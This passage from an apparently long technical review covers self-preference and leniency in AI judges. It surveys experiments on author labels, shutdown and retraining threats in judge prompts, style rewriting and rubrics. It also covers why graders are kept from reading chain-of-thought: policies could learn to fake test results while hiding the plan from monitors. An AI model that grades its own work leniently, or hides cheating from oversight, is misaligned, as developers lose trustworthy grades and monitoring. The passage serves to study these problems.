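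The second round added the labels. For each judge, Chae and colleagues found 40 pairs of sets, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored nearly the same in the blind round. The judge then graded every set under both labels. One version of the prompt introduced the set as "your own selection" and the other attributed it to "another language model". Each judge saw one set at a time and scored it three times per label, which gave 4,800 gradings in total.

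| True source of the set | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The important comparison is between the columns, where the self-label added about 0.43 points, as much to other models' sets as to the judge's own. The gain ranged from 0.29 points for coherence to 0.57 for dimensionality. All ten judges scored sets higher under the self-label than under the other label. The two rows are almost the same because the researchers matched the sets on their blind scores, so their similarity isn't further evidence against self-preference.

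Compared with blind scoring, the label "your own selection" raised scores by about 0.15 points on average across the ten judges, while "another language model" lowered them by about 0.28. Six judges showed both effects. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were more generous to sets labelled as their own but did not significantly mark down those labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 did the opposite, and Llama 4 Maverick marked sets down under either label.

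Deleting a label therefore won't always make a judge stricter. A developer whose prompt attributes the work to another model should expect a higher average score after removing that phrase. Removing it still makes sense because the same set of story constraints cannot deserve both 4.9 and 4.5, so at least one of the labels introduces an error. The experiment cannot show which, because such sets have no correct score and the researchers did not check their criteria against human opinion. For the same reason, nobody can compute a catch rate or J from the experiment.

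Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled round with 90 research proposals written by the ten models and rewritten in a uniform style by another model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On a scale from 1 to 10, the self-label raised the overall score by 0.20, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It had no significant effect on expected effectiveness, and it lowered feasibility by 0.12. The overall bias was smaller than for the story sets, at about 2% of the length of the scale compared with 7%, and it no longer raised scores on every criterion. Perhaps judges associate work by language models with exciting ideas that are hard to carry out, but then it is odd that the label "another language model" didn't have the same effect.

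An author label that raises every score in a group equally does no harm in GRPO, but it does in filtering. The shift also matters when the judge produces a preference label by scoring one answer as its own and the other as another model's. A shift of 0.43 points could then reverse the order of any two answers whose scores differ by less than that.

### Stated consequences

A judge's prompt can also describe how the grades will affect the author. In *Context Over Content* (April 2026), Gupta, Nair and colleagues tested whether such information makes judges more lenient. They collected 1,520 responses to prompts from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and from MT-Bench, which contains ordinary questions. The responses included safe and helpful answers, subtly harmful or misleading ones, refusals, and plainly harmful answers. The researchers fixed the responses before grading began,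 so every judge saw the same ones throughout.

Three judges labelled each response safe or unsafe. Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 answered directly, while a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning first. Each judge worked under four system prompts. One said only that the judge was a helpful assistant, and the other three added a consequence of the scores. In the first of these, models with consistently low scores would be retrained. In the second, they "will be decommissioned and permanently removed from production deployment". In the third, models with consistently high scores would be released to millions of users. The judges made 18,240 judgments in total.

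The researchers expected threats of retraining and shutdown to make the judges lenient, and the prospect of wide deployment to make them strict. On the two safety benchmarks, the deployment note produced the largest fall in unsafe verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench responses unsafe without a note and 23.3% with the deployment note, a difference of about 15 responses out of 150. Gupta and colleagues suggest that any mention of high stakes triggers a habit of avoiding conflict that the models learned from training on human feedback, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

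The judges may have given fewer unsafe verdicts only because they raised their threshold for calling something unsafe. We can check this by computing J from the published rates. The results for the subtly harmful and the safe, helpful responses on HarmBench are as follows.

| Judge | No note | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
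| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Discrimination between safe and harmful responses fell in eight of the nine cases. The judges rejected slightly fewer safe responses in most cases, but their ability to catch harmful ones fell by more. If these figures are right, the notes made the judges less discerning as well as more lenient, and deleting the notes would improve their grading.

There are several reasons to be cautious about this effect, which is mostly confined to HarmBench. Each judge graded four types of response under three notes, which gives 36 comparisons with the plain prompt per benchmark. On HarmBench, the share of unsafe verdicts fell in 30 comparisons, rose in three and stayed the same in three, with an average fall of 2.7 percentage points. On WildGuard, it fell in 16, rose in 13 and stayed the same in seven, with an average fall of only 0.5 points. Gupta and colleagues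 count a comparison as lenient even if the share did not change. They report 58 lenient comparisons out of 72, but their full tables show 56, ten of which had no change. Their significance test also treats the 72 comparisons as independent, although those for the three notes use the same responses and baseline.

The quality labels are doubtful too. A response is labelled subtly harmful because a model was told to write it that way, and nobody checked the result. The paper's example omits the safety advice but does explain that mixing bleach with ammonia-based cleaners releases a toxic vapour, so a judge that calls it safe may well be right.

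The experiment also did not completely isolate the effect of the stated consequence. The researchers describe the addition as a single sentence, but each note has two, and the first tells the judge what the evaluation is for, such as "a critical safety audit". A neutral note of the same length would have shown how much any extra context matters. DeepSeek-R1 also ran with some randomness, so a few of its verdicts would probably have changed on a second run with the same prompt. All three judges date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may react differently.

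Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for words and phrases such as "retrain", "shut down", "millions of users" and "consequence", and report no hits in 4,560 judgments made with a note. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal this kind of bias. A keyword search can miss a paraphrase, but finding no hits at all is strange. The list also includes "production" and "permanently", which a model would be expected to use occasionally when discussing thousands of answers about weapons, chemicals and crime, whatever the system prompt says. The search may have been run on the wrong text. The full tables also cover only 3,460 of the 4,560 judgments, and some of this judge's MT-Bench cells contain as few as nine. The result doesn't justify much confidence until someone reads a sample of the reasoning.

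Even so, developers can delete any sentence that tells a judge what will happen to the author, since including it has no benefit and removing it does no harm. The weak evidence matters more for anyone trying to estimate how much such notes have made existing judges more lenient.

### What laboratories let their graders see

Laboratories have also published rules on whether a grader should see the policy's own reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which sets out guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks developers should have before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning.

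OpenAI's reason concerns monitoring. Separate systems read the policy's reasoning to catch plans to cheat, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a model as easier to monitor if it states such plans openly. A grader that also reads the reasoning might mark an answer down because the policy wrote that it would fake a test result. The policy could then earn a better grade by faking the result without writing down the plan, so training would make the cheating harder to see without making it less common.

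The same rule keeps the grader from reading the author's argument for its answer, which can reduce leniency if confident reasoning sways the grader. It also hides passages that would have exposed cheating. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments, and under this rule the graders have to detect the exploit from the model's actions and final answer.

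Developers who have such a rule can still break it by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from Redwood Research, collects several cases in which Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning by mistake. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos disclosed that a technical error had shown about 8% of the reasoning to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6 on a much smaller scale. Author names and consequences could leak into a prompt in the same way, so developers who want to keep them out should search the text that reached the judge, not just the template.

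### Bias that remains without the labels

Deleting a label removes only the bias that the label caused. In Saraf and colleagues' test, Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time even with no names present, while the other two judges chose them between 7% and 12% of the time. Gemini may have recognised its own style, or it may favour the kind of post it writes. Chae and colleagues found no common self-preference in their blind round, but they had removed style from the task, which is rarely possible with real work. They leave open whether hiding authorship reliably suppresses the bias in other settings.

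Developers can measure how labels affect their own judge's scores by repeating the KAIST design on a sample of their data. They have the judge grade the same answers with no label, with a self-label and with another model's label, and compare the scores. If the answers already have trusted verdicts, developers can also compare J, which Chae and colleagues could not do. A judge whose scores stay the same doesn't respond to the label, although it may still be lenient for other reasons.

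Much of the leniency in these experiments was present without author labels or stated consequences. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 gave nearly everything similar scores in the blind round. DeepSeek-R1 rated only 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench responses unsafe when its prompt didn't mention consequences. Removing the deployment note would raise its rate from 23.3% back to 33.1%, but about two-thirds of those responses would still pass.

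## Rewriting the work so that its style does not reveal its author

Models differ in word choice, answer layout and coding idioms, and a judge may respond to these traits even when its prompt doesn't name the author. Developers can try to hide the traits by rewriting answers before the judge sees them. In experiments, changing a few words reduced self-preference, but one of the more thorough rewrites increased it.

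### Recognition and familiarity

Two accounts from 2024 explain why a judge might favour its own unlabelled work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed self-recognition, in which the judge can tell which answer it wrote and prefers it for that reason. They found that models that were better at picking out their own summaries of news articles also preferred them more strongly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed familiarity, because they found that judges favour easily predicted text whether or not the judge wrote it.

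Both accounts predict that disguising an answer's style will reduce the bias, so a successful disguise doesn't show which is right. Later tests have not settled the question either. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites two studies that found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested both accounts on nine judges. It divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own failed work by how often it wrongly passed unrelated models' failed work, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for programs the judge recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. On simple instructions such as "no commas", recognition made little difference (1.16 against 1.09).

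If familiarity were the whole cause, a judge would treat its own and other models' work alike when it found both equally easy to predict. This was roughly true of the simple instructions, where the ratio was 0.94 for the most predictable quarter of the work, but for programs the ratio was still 1.48. Chae and colleagues also doubt that familiarity matters much, at least in their setting, because each judge's own story constraints should have been the most familiar to it, yet judges did not generally favour their own in the blind round.

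### Judges and their own mistakes

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tests rewriting most directly. A judge that prefers its own answer may be right, so Mahbub and Feng needed questions with known answers. They used 2,086 multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages average about 4,200 words. Five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) each chose one of four options for every question and gave a short reason.

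The same models then judged pairs of these answers, with the passage and question in view. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order, as well as pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. From the rest, they selected the cases in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other answer was right. A judge's accuracy on these cases is how often it rejects its own wrong answers.

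The three larger judges were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell further when the wrong answer was their own. DeepSeek-V3's verdicts gave it a 73% win rate against the other models, but its true rate was 66%. The two smaller judges underrated themselves.

In a separate prompt, Mahbub and Feng asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. Across roughly 6,700 cases in which the judge's answer was wrong, the correlation between claiming an answer and preferring it was 0.63. This strong correlation doesn't establish that recognition causes the preference. A judge that has to guess which answer it wrote may choose the one it rates as correct, since that is the answer it would have given. It would then pick the same answer in both tests without recognizing its own style.

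### Replacing two words

For the first rewrite, another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, avoiding very common words and any that appeared in the question. The rival's answer stayed the same. Mahbub and Feng chose such a small edit because some detectors of machine-written text rely on a similar effect, in which changing a few words makes a passage much less predictable to the model that wrote it.

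All five judges became better at rejecting their own wrong answers, and they recognised their own work less often. Four further judges showed the same pattern:

| Judge | Rejected its own wrong answer, before | After | Recognised its own answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
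| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

The gains are modest, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The table only weakly supports the idea that the edit works by preventing judges from recognising their own answers. Mistral-Small gained the most, although it hardly ever recognised its own answers before the edit. Kimi-K2's recognition fell by about one point, while its catch rate rose by more than three.

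An edit that makes a judge less likely to choose its own answers could also make it reject the right ones. When Mahbub and Feng included the cases in which the judge's answer was right, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, though by less than half a point for three of those. It fell by 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.1 for Llama-4-Maverick, two of the three judges with the clearest self-preference. If the DeepSeek figure is in percentage points and its answer is right in 66% of pairs, the share of its own wrong answers that it rejects would have to rise by about nine points for it to get any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For this judge, the edit may have mostly shifted votes away from its own answers, whether they were right or wrong.

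The judges might also have liked the edited answers less because the edit made them worse. To check this, the researchers showed the same pairs, before and after editing, to judges that had written neither answer. Every judge's preferences changed much more when the edited answer was its own. Thirty human annotators also compared the two versions of 500 answers, with five people assessing each, and found no difference in quality. These results make it unlikely that a loss of quality explains the change. But they don't show whether judges favor their own answers because they recognize them or because the text is familiar, since the new words would make the text less predictable mainly to the judge that wrote it.

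### Restyling code

Mahbub and Feng also had Qwen3-Coder-480B rewrite programs. It changed the style of the code, for example by turning a step-by-step loop into a more declarative form, but left the comments alone. The researchers then ran both versions on the problem's test cases, a check that has no equivalent for prose, and threw out the 2% of programs whose output had changed.

Two judges, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, compared their own faulty programs with working ones by six other models. After the rewrite, accuracy rose in eight of the twelve pairings of judge and rival and stayed the same in four. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 39% to 50% against GPT-4o and from 23% to 55% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some pairings seem to rest on about a dozen programs, so the individual figures are rough. Again, changes in recognition did not closely match the gains in accuracy. Against GPT-3.5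 Turbo, Llama-3.3-70B recognised its own code about as often after the rewrite (14.3%) as before (13.6%), even though its accuracy more than doubled.

### Having the judge paraphrase its rival

Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Judges became better at identifying their own answers and chose their own wrong answers more often. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that if small changes to style help, making the two answers match in style should help more.

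The researchers conclude that self-preference has more than one source. A judge may favour an answer because of its style or because it agrees with the answer's claims. When the styles are equalised, the judge picks the answer whose claims it agrees with. On this view, disguising the style cannot completely remove the bias, because a judge has to rely on its own assessment of what is correct.

Agreement explains why some bias would survive the paraphrase, but not why the bias grew. The judge disagreed with its rival before the paraphrase too, so removing one of two sources of bias should have reduced it. Style may have been distracting the judge from the content, or the paraphrase may have weakened the rival's case. The judge was restating an argument for an option it had rejected, and it may have dropped the detail that made the argument convincing. Mahbub and Feng describe the check with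 outside judges only for the synonym edit, so the second possibility remains open.

A further experiment tested whether judges favour their own style over answers that agree with theirs. Each judge saw its own wrong option defended with the rival's reasoning, and the rival's right option defended with reasoning the judge had written. The three stronger judges moved towards the right option, which the researchers take as a sign that they favour their own writing even over their own earlier choice. The two weaker judges moved further towards their wrong option. A simpler reading is that all five followed the better argument, since the stronger models probably wrote better ones and the study did not control for how persuasive the reasons were.

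### How much of the bias depends on authorship

All these experiments count a vote for the judge's own wrong answer as self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that judges are likely to struggle to grade answers to questions they got wrong themselves, so the judge might have voted for a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it.

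Their remedy is to replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and have the judge compare that with the same right answer. They then calculate:

self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On reading-comprehension questions like those Mahbub and Feng used, Llama-4-Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3% and other models' wrong answers about 28.8%, so only 6.5 points depended on authorship. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave other models' wrong answers a higher probability than their own, by 6.5 and 7.6 points. Mahbub and Feng also found no harmful self-preference in the smaller judges.

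Roytburg and colleagues applied the method to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 pairs. On average, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. About half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no self-preference or the reverse. The reversals include the news summaries behind the self-recognition account. When GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse, GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's.

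The average hides large differences between judges, partly because negative results offset positive ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23.3 points, down from 65.4, and Qwen2.5-72B by 19.3, down from 62.0. Larger models, which developers are more likely to use as judges, tended to keep more of their bias.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute most of the rest to uncertainty, but the baseline would give the same result for a judge that was confidently wrong. If a judge believes that option B is correct, it will favour any answer that says B. This is close to what Mahbub and Feng call agreement, so the two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. One relevant robustness check used only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge, so that only the reasoning differed. Across tests of mathematics,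 code and general knowledge, three of eleven judges (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) still favoured their own version by 8 to 13 points. The sizes of these preferences are uncertain, because the unfiltered figures given beside them don't match the averages of the main results.

Rewriting can remove only the part of the bias that depends on who wrote the answer. For Llama-4-Scout on reading comprehension, that is at most about 6.5 points, and for the two smaller judges there is nothing to remove. Yet the synonym edit made even the smaller judges more accurate when judging their own mistakes. Perhaps a judge's verdicts on questions it got wrong are so unstable that almost any edit changes some of them. The check with outside judges can't rule this out, since many of those judges had presumably answered the question correctly and gave more stable verdicts. A better check would be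 to make the same synonym edit to the judge's own wrong answer and to another model's wrong answer, and compare the effects. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the reading-comprehension test but did not report results for the rewrites.

Other recent measurements also disagree. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judges with human raters and with six unrelated judges, and finds that most judges favour answers from their own model or family more than either group does. This baseline accounts for tastes that judges share, but not for the difficulty a judge has with questions it got wrong.

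Żatuchin looked for self-preference in an earlier experiment in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same product, film or research paper, one written by a person and the other by a model. The models favoured their own descriptions over other models' by only 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). But all five strongly preferred machine-written text. Each chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in whether models share the same preferences, and the models all date from 2024 or earlier. If the result holds for newer models, disguising which model wrote an answer won't stop them from favouring machine-written answers over human ones.

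### Rewriting both answers in one style

Mahbub and Feng changed one answer in each pair, whereas Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had a third model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite both. They used open-ended requests and measured bias as the difference between how often a judge preferred its own answers and how often a reference group of other models preferred those same answers.

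| Judge | Style of the rewrite | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

All four judges showed less bias, but only the first result is large. The test used 500 requests, so the change for the largest Qwen model amounts to about four verdicts. Chen and colleagues also had no baseline for a judge's general weakness. A small judge that chose almost at random would appear to favour its own answers if they were usually the worse ones. If DeepSeek-V3 improved the weaker answers as it rewrote them, the measured bias would shrink without any change in the judge.

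To check that the rewrites kept the meaning, the researchers converted one model's original and rewritten answers into numerical representations and plotted them. The two sets largely overlapped. Such a plot would reveal a change of subject, but probably not the small errors a judge often needs to catch, such as a wrong date or a missing "not".

### What rewriting costs

Rewriting takes an extra model call per answer, so a GRPO group of eight needs eight more calls before grading starts. Each call can also change the content. The rewriter may add an error, or it may correct one and cause the judge to pass flawed work. In training, the policy would receive the grade for the rewritten answer while learning from the original. Even a two-word edit can be wrong in a contract or a proof, where near-synonyms have different meanings. When the task is to write well, a rewrite removes part of what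 the judge is supposed to grade.

The synonym edit takes less work and is safer, but Mahbub and Feng applied it only to the judge's own answer. A developer who knows which answer that is could use an unrelated judge instead of editing the text. A developer who doesn't know would have to edit both answers, which they did not test.

In GRPO, rewriting could help if some answers in a group sound more like the judge than others do, because the policy might otherwise learn to imitate the judge's style. Rewriting is more obviously useful in preference labelling and filtering, when the judge chooses among answers from several models.

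Hiding a work's author by rewriting it does not make a judge stricter with flawed work in general. If rewriting removed all of Llama-4-Scout's self-preference as a judge in the reading-comprehension test, its own wrong answers would still have about a 29% chance of beating the right one, the same as anyone else's wrong answers.

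## Scoring against a written rubric

A rubric replaces one overall score with separate verdicts on several criteria. It is meant to reduce a judge's leniency towards all work, whereas hiding or disguising the author removes, at best, the extra leniency the judge shows towards its own. Rubrics tend to lower scores. But when Pombal and colleagues used simple instructions that a program could check, eight of their twelve judges still marked most of the failures as passes.

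### How a rubric produces a score

In the simplest kind of rubric, each criterion takes a yes-or-no verdict. A criterion with a negative weight is a penalty for a particular fault. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe an open-source grading toolkit that combines the verdicts like this:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

A verdict is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The toolkit raises negative scores to 0. Penalties don't count in the denominator, so an answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 1.

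Suppose a model is asked why summer is warmer than winter and answers: "The Earth's axis is tilted. In June the northern half leans towards the Sun, so it is closer to the Sun and warms up, while the southern half has its winter." This explanation is wrong, because the tilt makes almost no difference to either half's distance from the Sun, and the Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July. A judge giving one overall score might still award it 7 out of 10, because it is clear, mentions the tilt and gets the hemispheres right. A rubric might grade the same answer as follows.

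| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the Earth's axis is tilted | 3 | Met | 3 |
| Explains that sunlight arrives at a steeper angle in summer | 3 | Not met | 0 |
| States that summer days are longer | 2 | Not met | 0 |
| States that the two hemispheres have opposite seasons | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Attributes the warmth to being closer to the Sun | −4 | Met | −4 |

The points add up to 1 and the positive weights to 10, so the score is 0.1. The score is this low only because someone anticipated the mistake and included the last row. Without that row, the answer would get 0.5.

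Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that adding up points also hides differences between answers. An answer that explained the angle of sunlight and the longer days but also blamed distance would score 0.1 too, although it contains more of the real explanation.

Some qualities come in degrees, so a criterion can have several levels, each with a written description called an anchor. In the example, an answer might earn half the points for the second criterion by stating that summer sunlight is stronger without explaining why. Developers can also give the judge a reference answer to compare with the one it is grading.

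Rao and Callison-Burch let the judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion. In their benchmark tests, the toolkit usually left such criteria out of the calculation, which gives the judge another way to be lenient. If the judge gave that reply for the second and third criteria in the example, the denominator would fall to 5 and the score would double to 0.2.

### Where the judge still has discretion

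A judge giving an overall score can let good writing make up for a factual error without anyone noticing. With a rubric, it has to find something specific in the answer to justify each "met" verdict, and a person can check that verdict. This should make leniency harder if the criteria are specific. A vague criterion such as "explains the cause well" would let the judge go back to scoring by overall impression. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that uses rubrics, requires each criterion to be clear, measurable and independent of the others, and to test exactly one thing.

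Even a well-written criterion leaves borderline cases. A generous judge might decide that "leans towards the Sun" covers the angle of sunlight, which would raise the score in the example from 0.1 to 0.4. Pombal and colleagues tried to settle one such question in their instructions to judges for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics. If a criterion lists side effects after "such as", an answer can meet it by naming a different side effect. This rule is reasonable, but it makes the criterion easier to pass.

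Rao and Callison-Burch measured how much leniency remained when Gemini 3 Flash graded 100 chatbot conversations on six criteria. On factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion, it matched the reference grade 87% of the time. On the four criteria with graded levels, it matched the reference level exactly only 38% to 58% of the time, although it was usually within one step. Its overall scores were still too high by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The conversations and reference grades were synthetic, so the exact figure may not carry over to real work.

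A rubric also doesn't make different judges equally strict. In another of their tests, two judges graded reports by AI research tools against the same 931 criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave OpenAI's tool an average of 0.62, and Gemini 3 Flash gave it 0.77. Both judges ranked the three tools in the same order, but a developer who kept only reports above a fixed score would keep more reports with Gemini as the judge.

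*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change depending on which other criteria it assesses at the same time. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore use a separate call for each criterion. For a GRPO group of eight answers and a rubric of ten criteria, that means 80 calls.

### Leniency when a program can check the criteria

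If vague criteria were the main cause of leniency, objective criteria should nearly eliminate it. Pombal and colleagues tested this with twelve judges from five model families, which graded their own and one another's work. One task used 541 prompts from IFEval with instructions such as "no commas". The other used 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench with 5,685 unit tests as the criteria, and the judge had to decide whether a program would pass each test. Software supplied the correct verdicts for both tasks.

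Their self-preference ratio is the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failed criteria, divided by its average rate for models outside its family. A ratio of 1.5 means that the judge wrongly passes its own failures 50% more often than those of the other models. The table shows four of the judges.

| Task | Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
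| Instructions | Gemma 3 27B | 94.9% | 87.6% | 1.08 |
| Instructions | Qwen 3 235B | 80.0% | 61.7% | 1.30 |
| Instructions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.8% | 39.8% | 1.15 |
| Instructions | GPT-5 | 21.9% | 14.9% | 1.47 |
| Code | Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Code | Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 |
| Code | GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |

Objective criteria did not remove self-preference. Eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1 on the instructions, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On code, it was significant for eight.

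The larger problem is that the eight Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges passed between 62% and 96% of unrelated models' failures on the instructions. Their accuracy looks respectable because failures were rare, at 1,030 out of 10,008 verdicts. Gemma 3 27B was 89% accurate, about the same as if it had passed everything. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less accurate, at 81%, but much better at telling met criteria from unmet ones. The published counts imply a J of roughly 0.44 for Haiku and 0.09 for Gemma. Judges may have trouble with an instruction such as "no commas" because, however precisely it is worded, they have to search the whole text for an exception.

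### GPT-5's ratio of 20

GPT-5 was 97% accurate on code but had by far the highest ratio. It wrongly passed 128 of its own 337 failed tests (38.0%), compared with an average of 1.9% for unrelated models. Its ratio is so large mainly because 1.9% is so small. Claude Haiku 4.5 also passed 38.0% of its own failures, but its ratio was only 1.71 because it passed many of the other models' failures too. The difference between the two rates is 36 percentage points for GPT-5 and 16 for Haiku. This difference is more useful than the ratio to a developer who wants to know how much flawed work will get through.

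GPT-5 was also the best of the twelve at programming, and its mistakes may have been harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing GPT-5 with one other strong model at a time, using only the tests that both had failed. The ratio fell to between 5.5 and 12.3, so the difficulty of the tests explains part of the gap. It may explain more of the gap than this check shows, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread a problem when writing its program, it would probably misread it again when judging. It would then pass its own program, which fits the misreading, and reject another model's program that failed in some other way.

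The 337 failures also come from a limited number of programs. Each problem had 32 tests on average, so a few bad programs could produce most of the failures. The published interval for the ratio, 16.6 to 24.6, treats each test as independent, so it is probably too narrow.

Letting judges reason for longer didn't help on the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at high reasoning effort, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63. The ratio also rises when a judge becomes better at catching other models' failures than its own, so the increase may not mean the model favoured itself more.

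### A committee of five judges

Pombal and colleagues then formed a committee of five judges, one from each model family, and combined their verdicts by majority vote. The table compares each member's ratio for its own work with the committee's ratio for the same work.

| Member | Instructions, alone | Instructions, committee | Code, alone | Code, committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 |
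| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 0.97 | 1.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 1.29 |

On code, the committee's ratio was significantly lower for every member except Qwen. On the instructions, no change was significant. The paper also compares about 2,500 possible committees, but it uses the average of their members' individual ratios rather than their combined verdicts, so the comparison doesn't show which committees would reduce self-preference most. Committees with more accurate members had higher average ratios, and the number of model families made little or no difference.

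The researchers conclude that a committee reduces self-preference without eliminating it. They attribute part of the remainder to mistakes the judges share, since the five judges agreed more than chance would predict even on criteria that every model had failed. But the committee figures may also reflect how hard each model's failures are to catch. Gemma's ratio of 0.41 probably means that its programs had faults that were easy to see, rather than that the committee was biased against them. Similarly, much of GPT-5's remaining ratio of 4.18 may come from faults that were hard for any judge to see, since GPT-5 had only one vote in five.

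### Other formats and medical conversations

Nine of the judges also graded the instruction tasks in other formats. Self-preference was clearly worst when they chose between two answers. It was about the same whether they gave a verdict on each criterion or a direct score, which was a fraction such as "2/3 criteria met". But the judges saw the same criteria in every format, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when a developer adds a rubric to a prompt that had none.

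HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria. Many of the criteria are subjective and can't be checked by a program, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges as the reference. They also subtracted each judge's average leniency to see which models it favoured. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5 overscored itself by about 4.6 points and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9.

Part of Gemma's bonus probably comes from weak judging. Collot and colleagues' formula implies that a judge that discriminates poorly makes good and bad models look more alike, and Gemma 3 4B underrated GPT-5, the best model in the test, by 12.5 points. However, it gave bonuses of only 1.6 and 0.5 points to two Llama models with lower reference scores than its own, but 8.5 and 5.8 points to Gemma 3 12B and 27B, the larger models in its own family. This suggests a preference for its family. Neither Llama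 judge favoured its own work, so the direction of the bias varies even with subjective criteria.

Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication, emergency referrals and global health, although the estimates are imprecise. It was also slightly stronger for negative criteria. These describe faults, so a lenient judge marks them "not met" even when the fault is present.

### Strict and lenient wording

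Developers can make a rubric harder or easier to pass by rewording it. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measured this by having judges label records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The policy had a strict and a lenient version, which covered the same risks. For example, the lenient version used "should avoid" and "clear and significant violations" where the strict one used "must not" and "any violation". Each judge graded the same 200 records under both versions.

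| Judge | Verdicts that changed | Unsafe to safe | Safe to unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 |
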